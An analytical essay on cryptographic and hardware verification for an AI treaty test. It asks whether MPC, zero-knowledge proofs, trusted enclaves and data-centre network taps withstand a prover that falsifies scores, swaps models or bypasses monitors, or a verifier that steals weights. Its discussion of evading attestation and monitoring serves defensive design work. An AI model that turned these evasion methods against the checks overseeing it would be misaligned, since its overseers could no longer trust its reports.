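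After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. In 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the commission's teams for several years, without the commission's knowledge, to place eavesdropping equipment in Iraq and listen to Iraqi military communications. Iraq also broke the inspection regime's rules by denying until 1995 that it had had an offensive biological weapons programme.

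In a treaty test, the equivalent of the UNSCOM case is a verifier that sends malformed messages to extract the model's weights. The prover has no better reason to trust the verifier than the verifier has to trust the prover. Daley writes that trusting the inspector does not amount to a security design.

### Satellite collisions, where the parties share an interest

Cryptographers have designed protocols for distrustful states. One application lets two satellite operators check whether their satellites might collide without revealing the satellites' exact trajectories. Scientific American described cryptography as a technique that "can eliminate the need for mutual trust" between operators. A semi-honest protocol cannot eliminate that need, because it is secure only if each operator trusts the other to follow the protocol.

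In *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016) designed a way for two parties to do this calculation securely. They say they do not assume that the players are semi-honest, but they prove security in the semi-honest setting. They then explain how to enforce honest behaviour by adding message authentication codes, which are secret-keyed tags that expose changes to the data. States that wanted to use the design would have to check whether the software they received included these codes.

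Cybernetica developed another version in a US defence research programme and, in *Estimate satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories*, presents it as a way to help build trust among nation states. This version runs on Sharemind, the company's platform for computing on secret-shared data. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) explains the assumptions behind Sharemind in a later project for the European Space Agency. Operators split their data among three servers, and Sharemind's most advanced scheme assumes that the servers do not collude and that any corrupt server still follows the protocol. Varkel describes MPC as useful for "mutually distrusting but cooperating organisations".

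The semi-honest assumption is reasonable for satellite operators. In 2009, an American and a Russian satellite collided and produced more than 2,000 trackable fragments, according to Varkel. An operator that falsifies the collision calculation may miss a warning and lose its own satellite, so both sides usually want the right answer. In the treaty test, a prover that is violating the treaty wants the wrong answer. A satellite operator might still cheat to find out where a rival's spy satellite is going, so the shared interest is a better reason to trust the result than to trust the other side to respect secrets.

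Brandon and colleagues recommend semi-honest security for coalitions with a common mission but consider malicious security necessary between "untrustworthy or uncooperative organizations". They tested both on a calculation that steers one satellite safely around another, using small radiation-tolerant computers. The two-party version took 7.38 seconds with semi-honest security. The fastest version secure against malicious parties took 965 seconds, well over their limit of about five minutes for safe operation.

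They conclude that, without an honest majority, MPC will mainly be useful for satellite coalitions in its semi-honest form. This conclusion is based on what current protocols can compute in the time available, which has no bearing on whether a partner can be trusted. Treaty inspectors may also have days to finish a test, so they have less need to accept weaker security for the sake of speed.

### Warhead inspections, where the host may lie

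Designers of warhead inspections assumed instead that the host might cheat. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted an inspector to confirm that a warhead matches a reference warhead without learning the design of either. They require the inspector to reject an invalid item with high probability, however the host tries to cheat. This is the soundness property of zero-knowledge proofs, applied to a physical object.

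They illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob accepts if the two totals are equal. He learns nothing useful about the number of marbles in each bag because he does not know how many were in the last two buckets to begin with.

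Bob does not have to assume that Alice filled the buckets honestly. If her bags are different, she could try to cheat by preparing one unequal pair that exactly cancels the difference, but she succeeds only if Bob leaves that pair until last, which happens one time in ten. If they repeat the whole procedure three times with fresh buckets, her chance falls to one in a thousand.

In the inspection, neutron detectors replace the buckets. Unprepared detectors would record an image that reveals the warhead's design, so the host secretly loads them with the "negative" of the image it expects from the reference warhead. If the inspected item matches the reference, the image and its negative add up to the same count everywhere, apart from statistical noise, and the design stays hidden. Glaser and colleagues simulated an earlier version with random starting values, and found that removing 800 grams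 of plutonium from the test object produced a visible difference.

A host trying to pass off a fake warhead could prepare one set of detectors for the real warhead and another for the fake. But the inspector decides at the last moment which set to use on which item, so the host has an even chance of being caught in each round. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. For five independent rounds, the figure would be about 97%, because the host would have to be lucky five times in a row to escape detection.

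The same group also designed for a dishonest inspector. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* says that a practical system must detect violations by the host and rule out even the possibility of snooping by the inspector.

The Sandia panel considered the inspector's late choice one of the most valuable parts of the proposal, but doubted that the cryptographic model fitted arms control closely. Besides the host that fails on purpose, Marleau and colleagues discuss two states that work together to deceive everyone else. A zero-knowledge proof convinces only the verifier who took part, since that verifier could have made up the record of the exchange, but states in an arms agreement may also want to convince third parties. The panel also pointed out that the items could match because they are all identical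 empty containers, so the inspector needs independent evidence that the reference warhead is real.

These limits don't change which kind of adversary to assume. The warhead inspection design assumes the host may lie because inspections exist to catch hosts who do. The treaty test has the same purpose, so it resembles the warhead problem much more than the satellite one.

### Where semi-honest protocols could still help

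Rival states might reasonably use a semi-honest protocol when neither has much to gain from cheating. For example, they could rehearse the treaty test with a public model and a list of harmless tasks, leaving no weights or secret questions to steal and no violation to hide. The rehearsal would show whether the software works, how long the test takes and where the two teams misunderstand each other.

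Such preparation has precedents. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War. Daley describes the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He suggests that AI needs much shorter cycles of joint testing, which could begin with unofficial or parallel national exercises.

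The United States and China have some official contacts to build on. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither step required either government to compute on the other's secrets.

Semi-honest protocols might also be useful on jointly controlled machines. The Open Skies Treaty lets states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, and the observed state may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Two states could similarly build, inspect and guard a computer together. If neither could alter its software, both would have grounds to expect the computer to follow the protocol, whatever either state intended.

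But if both states trusted such a machine completely, they could give it the model and the tasks and have it report the score. A semi-honest protocol would help if they trusted a set of jointly guarded machines to run the right software but worried that someone might later read the memory of one of them. The states would still need protection against tampering with the machines, which the semi-honest proof would not provide.

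Starting with a semi-honest protocol also carries the risk that two governments, after spending years building and testing it, will be reluctant to replace it when the stakes rise, especially if the secure version is much slower. They could reduce this risk by agreeing at the outset that results from the semi-honest protocol will not count as evidence of compliance.

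## Private model evaluation: which proposals assume that both sides follow the protocol

Researchers have proposed several ways to test a secret model on secret questions. Most of these proposals are for companies, research groups or regulators, and their assumptions about the participants are often reasonable in those settings. Only some papers state these assumptions plainly.

### TRUCE and its five trust arrangements

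TRUCE, a Microsoft Research platform for testing language models, is the existing system that most resembles the treaty test (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024). It is meant to keep test questions out of the data that companies use for training, because a model that has already seen the questions gets a misleadingly high score. *TRUCE* cites a survey which found that researchers had leaked about 4.7 million test items to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 just by testing those models.

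In TRUCE, one party holds the model's weights and the other holds *t* questions with their correct answers. The result *z*ᵢ is 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it does not, and the accuracy is (*z*₁ + … + *z*ₜ)/*t*. With 100 tasks, this is the treaty score divided by 100. The platform can calculate it under five arrangements:

- The model's owner answers the questions through its ordinary online service. It sees every question, so the other party has to trust it not to train on them.
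- If the model is publicly available, the owner of the questions runs the test on its own machines, and everybody else has to trust it to do so correctly.
- Both parties give their secrets to a third party that they trust.
- Both parties send their secrets, encrypted, to a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip that hides its data even from the machine's operator.
- The two parties run an MPC protocol between themselves, using a system called EzPC.

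Rival states have no trusted owner or third party, so they would have to choose between secure hardware and EzPC. Rajore and colleagues explain that the most efficient MPC systems, including EzPC, typically assume semi-honest behaviour, meaning that participants faithfully run the code they are given. They also point to other systems that avoid this assumption. They disclose the limitation one paragraph after writing that EzPC lets parties compute "without trusting any entity or each other", a description that on its own suggests much more protection than EzPC offers.

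The assumption that both sides follow the protocol is easier to accept for a public leaderboard than for a treaty. A company might want to falsify its score, but customers can try the model themselves and may notice that it performs worse than advertised. The verifier in the treaty test has no second source of information.

EzPC and similar systems also require every participant to know the model's architecture, such as the number and type of its layers. Only the weights stay secret. A state that regards its architecture as a military or commercial secret would therefore have to disclose it under EzPC, even to a verifier that followed the protocol. In TRUCE, the trusted execution environment can hide both the architecture and the weights.

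The arrangement using the owner's online service also relies on an unstated assumption that the answers come from the model being evaluated. Rajore and colleagues discuss the danger that the owner will train on the questions, but not the danger that it will answer them with a different model. Either could make the accuracy figure misleading. The omission matters little for their purpose of preventing leaked questions, but it would matter a great deal to a treaty inspector.

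### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give a general definition of the problem. Let *P*ₘ be the information that a model's owner wants to hide and *R*ₘ the information that it requires from the evaluator. *P*ₑ and *R*ₑ are the same for the evaluator. The two have a mutual privacy problem if each requires something that the other wants to hide:

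*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅  and  *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

In the treaty test, each side may want information that the other wants to keep secret. The verifier may want details of the model's architecture to be sure that it is testing the right model, and the prover may want to see the tasks to be sure that they measure what the treaty forbids.

The architecture can be valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including new architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They also point out that a developer might train on the evaluation tasks, and that tasks about subjects such as cyberattacks may themselves contain dangerous information. They mention that OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, because testing a model through its owner's service exposes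 the questions to the owner.

Bucknall and colleagues' definition of information includes assurances, for example that what the evaluator receives is accurate. On this reading, the verifier needs both the score of 62 and a good reason to believe it, and a semi-honest protocol supplies only the score. They also warn that an owner may have an incentive to swap model versions between the evaluation and the release. The definition covers what each side wants to know and hide, but not how either might behave during a protocol. They write about external evaluation of companies' models, including tests relevant to national security, and do not offer the definition as a protocol for treaties.

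### A test before two companies pool their data

*Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Asghar, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on joint model evaluation, explicitly makes a semi-honest assumption and gives a reason for it. In its example, one antivirus company has a model that classifies malicious software, and another has labelled samples that might improve it. They want to find out whether the samples would help before either reveals its model or its labels.

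The company with the samples encrypts the labels but sends the features unencrypted. This lets the model's owner do most of each training step at normal speed and use slow encrypted computation only for the parts that use the labels. The protocol adds random noise to the resulting model updates before decrypting them, so that they reveal little about any individual label. At the end, both companies learn whether the extra data improved the model's accuracy on a separate test set.

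Asghar and colleagues assume that both companies are honest-but-curious, and consider this reasonable because a company that falsified the test would risk exposure. Companies that decide to collaborate will later train a model on the unencrypted data, which should reproduce the earlier result. This reasoning does not apply to the treaty test, because the two states never open their secrets afterward to check.

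A footnote describes a simpler scheme in which the company with the labels decrypts the final result, and states the assumption that the company does so faithfully. If the prover did the decryption in the treaty test, it could decrypt a score of 62 and announce 42.

They also consider false inputs. Nobody could catch a company that invented its labels if it used the same ones before and after the agreement. But they prove that a model trained only on labels chosen without regard to the truth will, on average, be wrong half the time on a balanced test with two classes. A company that invents its labels is therefore likely to make its own data look useless. In the treaty test, by contrast, the prover wants a low score, so it gains by entering a bad model.

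### General appeals to privacy-preserving computation

Policy papers often recommend cryptography without saying what kind of cheating it should withstand. For example, Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, list MPC and zero-knowledge proofs among the techniques used by software from OpenMined, a nonprofit, but do not specify which kind of adversary either should withstand.

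One of Beers and Toner's case studies also assumes that the company under review acted honestly. The French video platform Dailymotion uploaded data about its recommendations to a secure server, and outside researchers ran approved code on the data. They found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. This finding is reliable only if the data Dailymotion chose to upload was accurate and complete. Beers and Toner do not say so when they describe the trial, although they later suggest that future versions could stop owners from deleting records or switching models. A second trial, with the British government's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic, used secure hardware instead of MPC.

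In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) similarly writes that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. One side would run agreed code on its private data, and the other could be certain that "the correct code was run against the correct data". A semi-honest protocol cannot provide this certainty, and even malicious security does not by itself show that the data are the correct ones.

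Harack does not specify a cryptographic adversary model, but he clearly expects states to cheat. He warns that current secure hardware was not designed to resist the great powers, and proposes combining cryptographic commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The danger is that engineers told to implement the general idea with "privacy-preserving computation" might choose the fastest MPC software available and end up with a system that assumes both sides follow the protocol.

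*Verification for International AI Governance*, a longer and more technically detailed report for states by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. None of these assumptions specifies what a state might do inside a cryptographic protocol.

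Their section on cryptography covers encryption, digital signatures and commitments. To make a commitment, the prover publishes a short code calculated from its data. If it later reveals different data, the code will not match. The verifier can ask to see a small random selection of the committed records, which the prover cannot predict when it makes the commitments. If 5% of the records break the treaty and the verifier can recognise a violation, opening 60 of them gives the verifier about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This check works against a cheating prover, but it does not give two states a way to run a secret model on secret tasks.

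### Proofs that expect the prover to cheat

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid much of this ambiguity because soundness is part of their definition. In a typical proof of inference, the prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights, runs the model on a question, and sends the answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.

*NanoZK*, a proof system for language models, has a definition that shows what the prover is up against. Let *c* be the commitment to the weights *W*, *x* the question and *f*(*W*, *x*) the model's true answer. *NanoZK* (2026) requires that for every efficient cheating provider that produces an answer *y*\* ≠ *f*(*W*, *x*) and a proof π\*,

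P(the verifier accepts π\*, *x*, *y*\* and *c*) ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is the security parameter. The provider may substitute another model, invent answers or forge proofs.

Many such systems rely on a method called sumcheck, which lets a verifier check a sum without adding up all its terms. Suppose a model has taken four tasks with the results 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the prover has committed to them. It now claims that the total is 2 when the true total is 3. Again using arithmetic modulo 101, the formula

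*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 − *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂

gives the four results at the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). An honest prover would begin by adding the cases *x*₂ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, which leaves the line 1 + *t*, with *t* in place of *x*₁. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, and they add up to 3. The lying prover needs a line whose two values add up to 2, so it might send the constant 1.

In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), the verifier responds by picking a random number and asking the prover to continue from there. If it picks 5, the true line has the value 6 and the false one 1, so the prover now has to defend another false claim. The verifier does the same with *x*₂, then compares the prover's last value with *F* itself. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so each round gives the lie at most a 1/101 chance of escaping detection, or about 2% over both rounds.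 Real systems use far larger numbers and catch a cheating prover "with overwhelming probability" (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

The prover still sees the verifier's tasks because it runs the model itself, and *NanoZK* explicitly leaves hiding them to MPC and homomorphic encryption. The prover could commit to its model before the verifier reveals any tasks, which would stop it from training that model on them. But the verifier could not safely reuse the tasks, and the prover would learn any dangerous information in them.

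Proofs may also reveal a model's architecture. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* that existing schemes for convolutional networks, which are often used for images, disclose the architecture completely. They propose a scheme that hides it.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, also distrust the model's owner, but they prove statistics such as error rates instead of individual answers. The owner does most of the testing and the auditor repeats a small part. If the owner reported twelve of the model's 62 successes as failures, an auditor that repeated 25 of the 100 tasks at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one false result. However, the auditor must be able to question the model directly, and the owner must not be able to change it once the audit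 begins, a condition Couteau and colleagues state explicitly. Their protocols are for auditors of commercial and public systems and are not designed to hide the questions from the owner.

A protocol that allows for a malicious prover may still prove too weak a statement for a treaty. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) treats the provider of a commercial AI service as fully malicious, but checks only a random sample of the computation to reduce overhead. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens (the short pieces of text that make up an answer) in every response and still pass. Song acknowledges this and is mainly concerned with companies that secretly save money by running a cheaper model. A prover in the treaty test would have a different aim, and could run the right model in full, then change a few tokens to spoil twelve answers. A stricter setting reduces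 the tolerance to 10%, but requires 2,073 samples instead of 315.

### Proofs that hide secrets only from an honest verifier

Soundness protects the verifier, while the prover relies on the zero-knowledge property. Full zero knowledge requires a simulator for every efficient strategy that a verifier might use. A weaker definition, honest-verifier zero knowledge, requires one only for a verifier that follows the protocol and draws its challenges at random. A proof that meets only this weaker definition can be secure against a malicious prover, but it is guaranteed to protect the prover's secrets only from a semi-honest verifier.

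The four task results show how this can go wrong. Suppose the prover is willing to reveal their total but not the individual results. At the end of the sumcheck, the verifier learns the value of *F* at the point it has chosen. At (5, 8) this is 33, which depends on all four results. To hide even this, the prover can add a mask and use

*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) + *m* · *x*₁(1 − *x*₁),

where *m* is a secret random number. The mask is zero whenever *x*₁ is 0 or 1, so the four results and their total stay the same. At (5, 8) it changes 33 to 33 − 20*m*, modulo 101, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A simulator can produce this value by drawing a random number. (A complete system also has to mask the lines sent in the earlier rounds.)

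An honest verifier would choose 0 or 1 for *x*₁ only about 2% of the time, and almost never in a system with realistically large numbers. A dishonest verifier can choose the point (0, 1) on purpose. This removes the mask and reveals the second result, 0, so the verifier learns that the model failed that task. If the committed numbers were weights, it could read a weight in the same way. The proof of honest-verifier zero knowledge would still be correct, because it covers only verifiers that choose their numbers at random.

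The prover can prevent this particular attack by refusing dangerous challenges. The Fiat–Shamir method is a more general remedy. It computes each challenge by hashing the earlier messages, so the verifier can't choose the challenges. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this method, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also presents a non-interactive proof, in which the verifier sends no challenges.

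When a hash function chooses the challenge instead of the verifier, the prover can privately try one false proof after another until it gets a favourable challenge. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If at least half of the computation is bad, 105 random checks all miss it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the prover's chance of success after 2⁶⁴ attempts is still at most about 2⁻⁴¹.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song requires zero knowledge to hold against anyone who obtains a proof, since customers may pass proofs on. A state that distrusts its inspector needs the same guarantee. But the system's newest "folded" version, which produced the reported proofs for several models, does not yet have a simulator, and Song lists this as an open problem. Until someone constructs one, there is no complete proof that this version hides the weights from any verifier, even an honest one.

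*Sable* (2026) is a proof system for models whose weights are already public, and its main proof is not zero-knowledge. According to the paper, a proof of this kind would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses. If each of a treaty test's 100 tasks needed one proof, the prover's weights would be exposed after about 200 tests, even if the verifier followed every instruction.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a zero-knowledge design for international agreements, but it covers training rather than testing. The developer commits to its data, architecture and starting weights, then publishes hashes of its calculations during training. An auditor later chooses random steps for the developer to prove. The developer's record is fixed before that choice is revealed, so the developer cannot prepare only those steps honestly.

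Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also want the auditor to install a device that records hashes of the traffic between the developer's machines, since a dishonest developer could otherwise invent a consistent record of training that never took place. The device has to read this traffic to hash it, so the developer needs assurance that it keeps only the hashes. The design is a research plan, and the team estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

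The table lists what each proposal assumes about the participants. "Both" means the model's owner and the party checking it, except in the antivirus example, where it means the two companies.

| Proposal | Protected party | Assumed conduct | Source of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajore and colleagues, owner's online service | Model's owner | Owner does not train on the questions and answers with the real model | First part stated, second part unstated |
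| Rajore and colleagues, EzPC | Both | Both follow the protocol | Stated |
| Asghar and colleagues | Both | Both follow the protocol | Stated, with a reason |
| Bucknall and colleagues, mutual privacy | Both | Not specified by the definition | Defines a problem, not a protocol |
| Beers and Toner, MPC and zero-knowledge proofs | Both | None named | General appeal |
| Harack, privacy-preserving computation | Both | None named for the cryptography | General appeal |
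| Harack and colleagues, commitments | Both | Prover may try to change its data | Built into commitments |
| Couteau and colleagues | Auditor | Owner may lie but cannot change the model | Stated |
| *NanoZK* | Both, but the provider sees the questions | Provider may cheat | Stated |
| Song | Both, but the provider sees the questions | Provider may cheat, and anyone may examine the proof | Stated, but the newest version lacks a full privacy proof |
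| *Sable* | Verifier | Prover may cheat, and the weights are already public | Soundness by definition, public weights stated |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Both | Developer may cheat | Stated |

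## Secure hardware and data-centre monitoring: where good conduct is assumed

The two states could also run the treaty test by sending the model and the tasks to a chip that neither can look inside. They would then depend on the chip, the company that made it and the building that houses it.

### How a trusted execution environment works

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) became popular because of cloud computing. A company that rents a server runs its software on a machine whose owner controls the operating system and can normally read everything in memory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the features meant to prevent the owner from reading that memory.

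The first is isolation. The chip reserves a protected area, often called an enclave, whose contents other programs can't read. Most of a computer's memory is on separate chips, so the processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it there, using a key that no software can read. The owner's software still manages the memory but can't read the encrypted data. It can see which parts of the memory the enclave uses and when, which sometimes reveals information about the enclave's contents.

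As the machine starts, the chip also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the data change, for each piece of software it loads and adds it to a tamper-evident record. It then issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains the result. The signing key traces back to a secret key that the manufacturer put into the chip, so anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Whoever requests an attestation includes a fresh random number, which stops the machine's owner from presenting an old attestation.

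For the treaty test, the states would agree on a program that takes a model and 100 tasks and outputs only the score. Each state would compute the program's expected measurement. If the enclave's attestation matched it, the prover would encrypt its weights and the verifier would encrypt its tasks so that only the enclave could read them. The program would then run the model on the tasks and output a signed score of 62.

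The measurement detects changes only in the code and data it covers. Suppose the program reads the number of tasks from a settings file that the chip does not measure. The prover could change the number from 100 to 50, so that no model could exceed the limit of 50, and the attestation would still match. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised such omissions as a source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service.

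### Whom a TEE guards against

The usual design treats the operator's software as hostile and should withstand an administrator with full control of the operating system, so it offers much more protection than a semi-honest protocol. The enclave calculates the total and signs it. The prover holds no share of the score, so it can't send 25 in place of 45.

This threat model largely excludes physical attacks by the operator and dishonesty by the manufacturer. Data centres use cameras and locked cages to keep employees from tampering with the chips, which works if the building's owner wants the chips left alone. Published physical attacks have extracted secrets from TEEs, and Gloria Z considers key extraction relatively easy in a treaty setting, for example by placing a device on the connection between processor and memory.

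The manufacturer is a risk because anyone who can use its signing keys can produce a valid attestation for any program, even without the chip. Suppose the manufacturer is in the verifier's country and the government obtains the keys. It could send the prover an attestation that falsely links the agreed program to an encryption key held on an ordinary computer. The prover would encrypt its weights with that key, and the verifier could read them. A prover that controlled the manufacturer could steal the tasks in the same way and also sign a false score.

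Relying on a TEE to verify a state that owns the building or controls the chip maker therefore resembles the semi-honest assumption. The state may study everything its software can read, but it is assumed not to open the server or forge a certificate. If it does either, the attestation can still look valid.

Physically breaking a TEE is much harder than sending a false share, because the prover needs equipment, skill and time alone with the chip, and guards can deny it that time. But a successful attack can do more damage. A prover that extracts the enclave's keys may be able to read the tasks as well as choose the score.

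Software attacks have sometimes succeeded too. Gloria Z cites Plundervolt, which used a software control to change the processor's voltage, causing calculation errors that leaked keys. Manufacturers try to fix such flaws because their threat model covers them. They have less reason to protect a chip from the government of the country where it is installed.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

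TEEs have already protected real secrets on both sides of an AI evaluation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The earlier trial by Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute used only public material, GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it on its own unreleased prompts. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the submission and approval of each side's code and data, and ran them in enclaves on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

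Both sides still had to trust PySyft and the chip makers' keys. Google's weights stayed on its own machines, so its main risk was that the code it had approved, or a flaw in the enclave, would leak them. The evaluators' risk was larger because Google owned both the model and the building. They had to trust Google not to attack its own hardware. Unless they could identify the model independently, they also had to trust that Google had loaded the one it claimed.

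Google has strong commercial reasons not to break into its own enclaves, since it sells the same protection to cloud customers. In the treaty test, the prover would also run its own enclaves, but it would have a reason to break into them, because it would want to hide its score of 62.

### A design for two hostile states

An attestation also describes only one program. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second virtual machine beside the attested one and run a forbidden model there. In a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, hiding 1% of the capacity would provide 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, the operator would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

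To rule this out, the verifier has to monitor the whole data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, 2026) assumes that both sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world, each colluding with all its domestic companies. It also assumes that the prover wants to do forbidden work on the monitored machines and that the verifier wants to steal the prover's weights, code and data.

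Cankaya has each state rely on its own processors rather than on a chip that both would have to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a backdoor in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The only parts that both states have to inspect and trust are simple ones without digital logic, such as glass-fibre splitters that copy a beam of light.

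1. A device called a network tap reads all the traffic on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It computes and signs hashes of the traffic without interpreting the contents.
2. The hashes go to the verifier over a fibre that a splitter also connects to the prover. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, which would expose a tap that was sending out anything else.
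3. The prover stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, along with a list of what it claims each part was for.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them through a one-way link into an air-gapped room, one with no uncontrolled connection to the outside, in the prover's data centre.
5. The prover supplies the matching data to at least three separately sourced computers in the room. The prover trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, runs the original AI computation again, and looks for treaty violations.
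6. The computers compare their findings. If they agree, a short result goes to both states.

The hashes commit the prover to its records, so it can't change them later without detection. If the prover keeps accurate records but lies about which model produced them, running the declared model again should give a different output. This check works only if an honest computation can be repeated exactly, so the prover must also record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together.

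The tap could still hide secrets in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover passes the hashes through its own gateway, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back and can send it on at random times. The verifier does not trust this gateway, so another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's device, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

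The computers in the room may need fast AI chips that their owners can't fully trust. A small, simple computer therefore gives the fast chip the inputs but not the output that the prover claimed, so the chip can't simply copy that output.

A verifier can reduce the work of checking by opening a small random sample of the committed records. If checking a false record always exposes it, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one when 1% of the records are false. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks. These numbers are the same for a small data centre and a very large one.

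The computers must agree before anything leaves the room, so one dishonest computer can block a result but not change it, as in a protocol secure with abort. Blocking a result can also leak information, since the verifier's computer could signal a single bit by deliberately failing. The states must therefore agree on how many failures they will tolerate before investigating.

The verifier's computer in Cankaya's room has the weights in readable form, which it never does in an MPC protocol, and only the air gap and the controlled links stop it from sending them out. Leaking even a few bits could matter. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the room if they become fast enough, and the verifier's computers would then no longer need to handle the data.

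Cankaya also assumes that both states are covert adversaries, which cheat only if they expect to go undetected. This makes random checks and overlapping defences effective, because a cheat has to get past all of them every time. They would not deter a state that no longer cares about being discovered. If such a prover disconnected the taps, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped, but it would not find out what the servers did next.

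### Guards, inspections and wiring

The design also assumes that the prover can communicate with the monitored servers only through the tapped link. If the prover secretly adds another cable, it can send the traffic for forbidden work over it while the tap still hashes everything on the monitored link and the prover answers every challenge correctly. The hashes and signatures are all correct, but none of them covers the traffic on the added cable.

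To prevent this, Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cabling of the taps, everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they touch. Sensors scan for suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors check random samples of the optical parts, sensors and tamper-evident seals, and confirm who made each device. The prover may insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, since a verifier could use a corrupt inspector to smuggle out secrets.

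Data-centre monitoring also depends on good conduct, in this case by the guards and inspectors. If the prover can recruit the people who watch the cables, careful checks on the computers won't help.

Cankaya presents the system as a draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. The draft assumes the system is installed correctly and leaves open how to install the taps, how to power them securely and where to put the verifier's end of the link. Some parts do not exist yet. For example, the system needs a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and nobody has built one purely in hardware, with no reprogrammable software. A state could also practise attacks in private on a copy of the system, then use only the most reliable attacks.

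### Which other safeguards survive tampering?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption about the prover, which it treats as a government that coordinates chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users against the verifier. It also warns that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The report covers only large-scale AI work, which it defines as using thousands of advanced chips for several months.

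They propose six layers of verification and argue that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. The table shows what their descriptions imply would happen if one state tampered with its own equipment.

| Layer | Prover tampers | Verifier tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Fails unless inspectors find the tampering | Verifier may have no equipment on site, but a chip maker it controls could add a backdoor |
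| Network taps | Can survive altered AI chips, but fails if traffic bypasses the taps | Taps could leak secrets unless the prover controls what leaves them |
| Power meters and other sensors, with some work run again | Can survive altered AI chips, but fails if the prover falsifies the readings | Sensors or analysis computers could leak secrets unless the prover controls what leaves them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence (three layers) | Does not depend on the equipment, and may expose the tampering | No monitoring equipment to alter, though interviews and spying can expose secrets |

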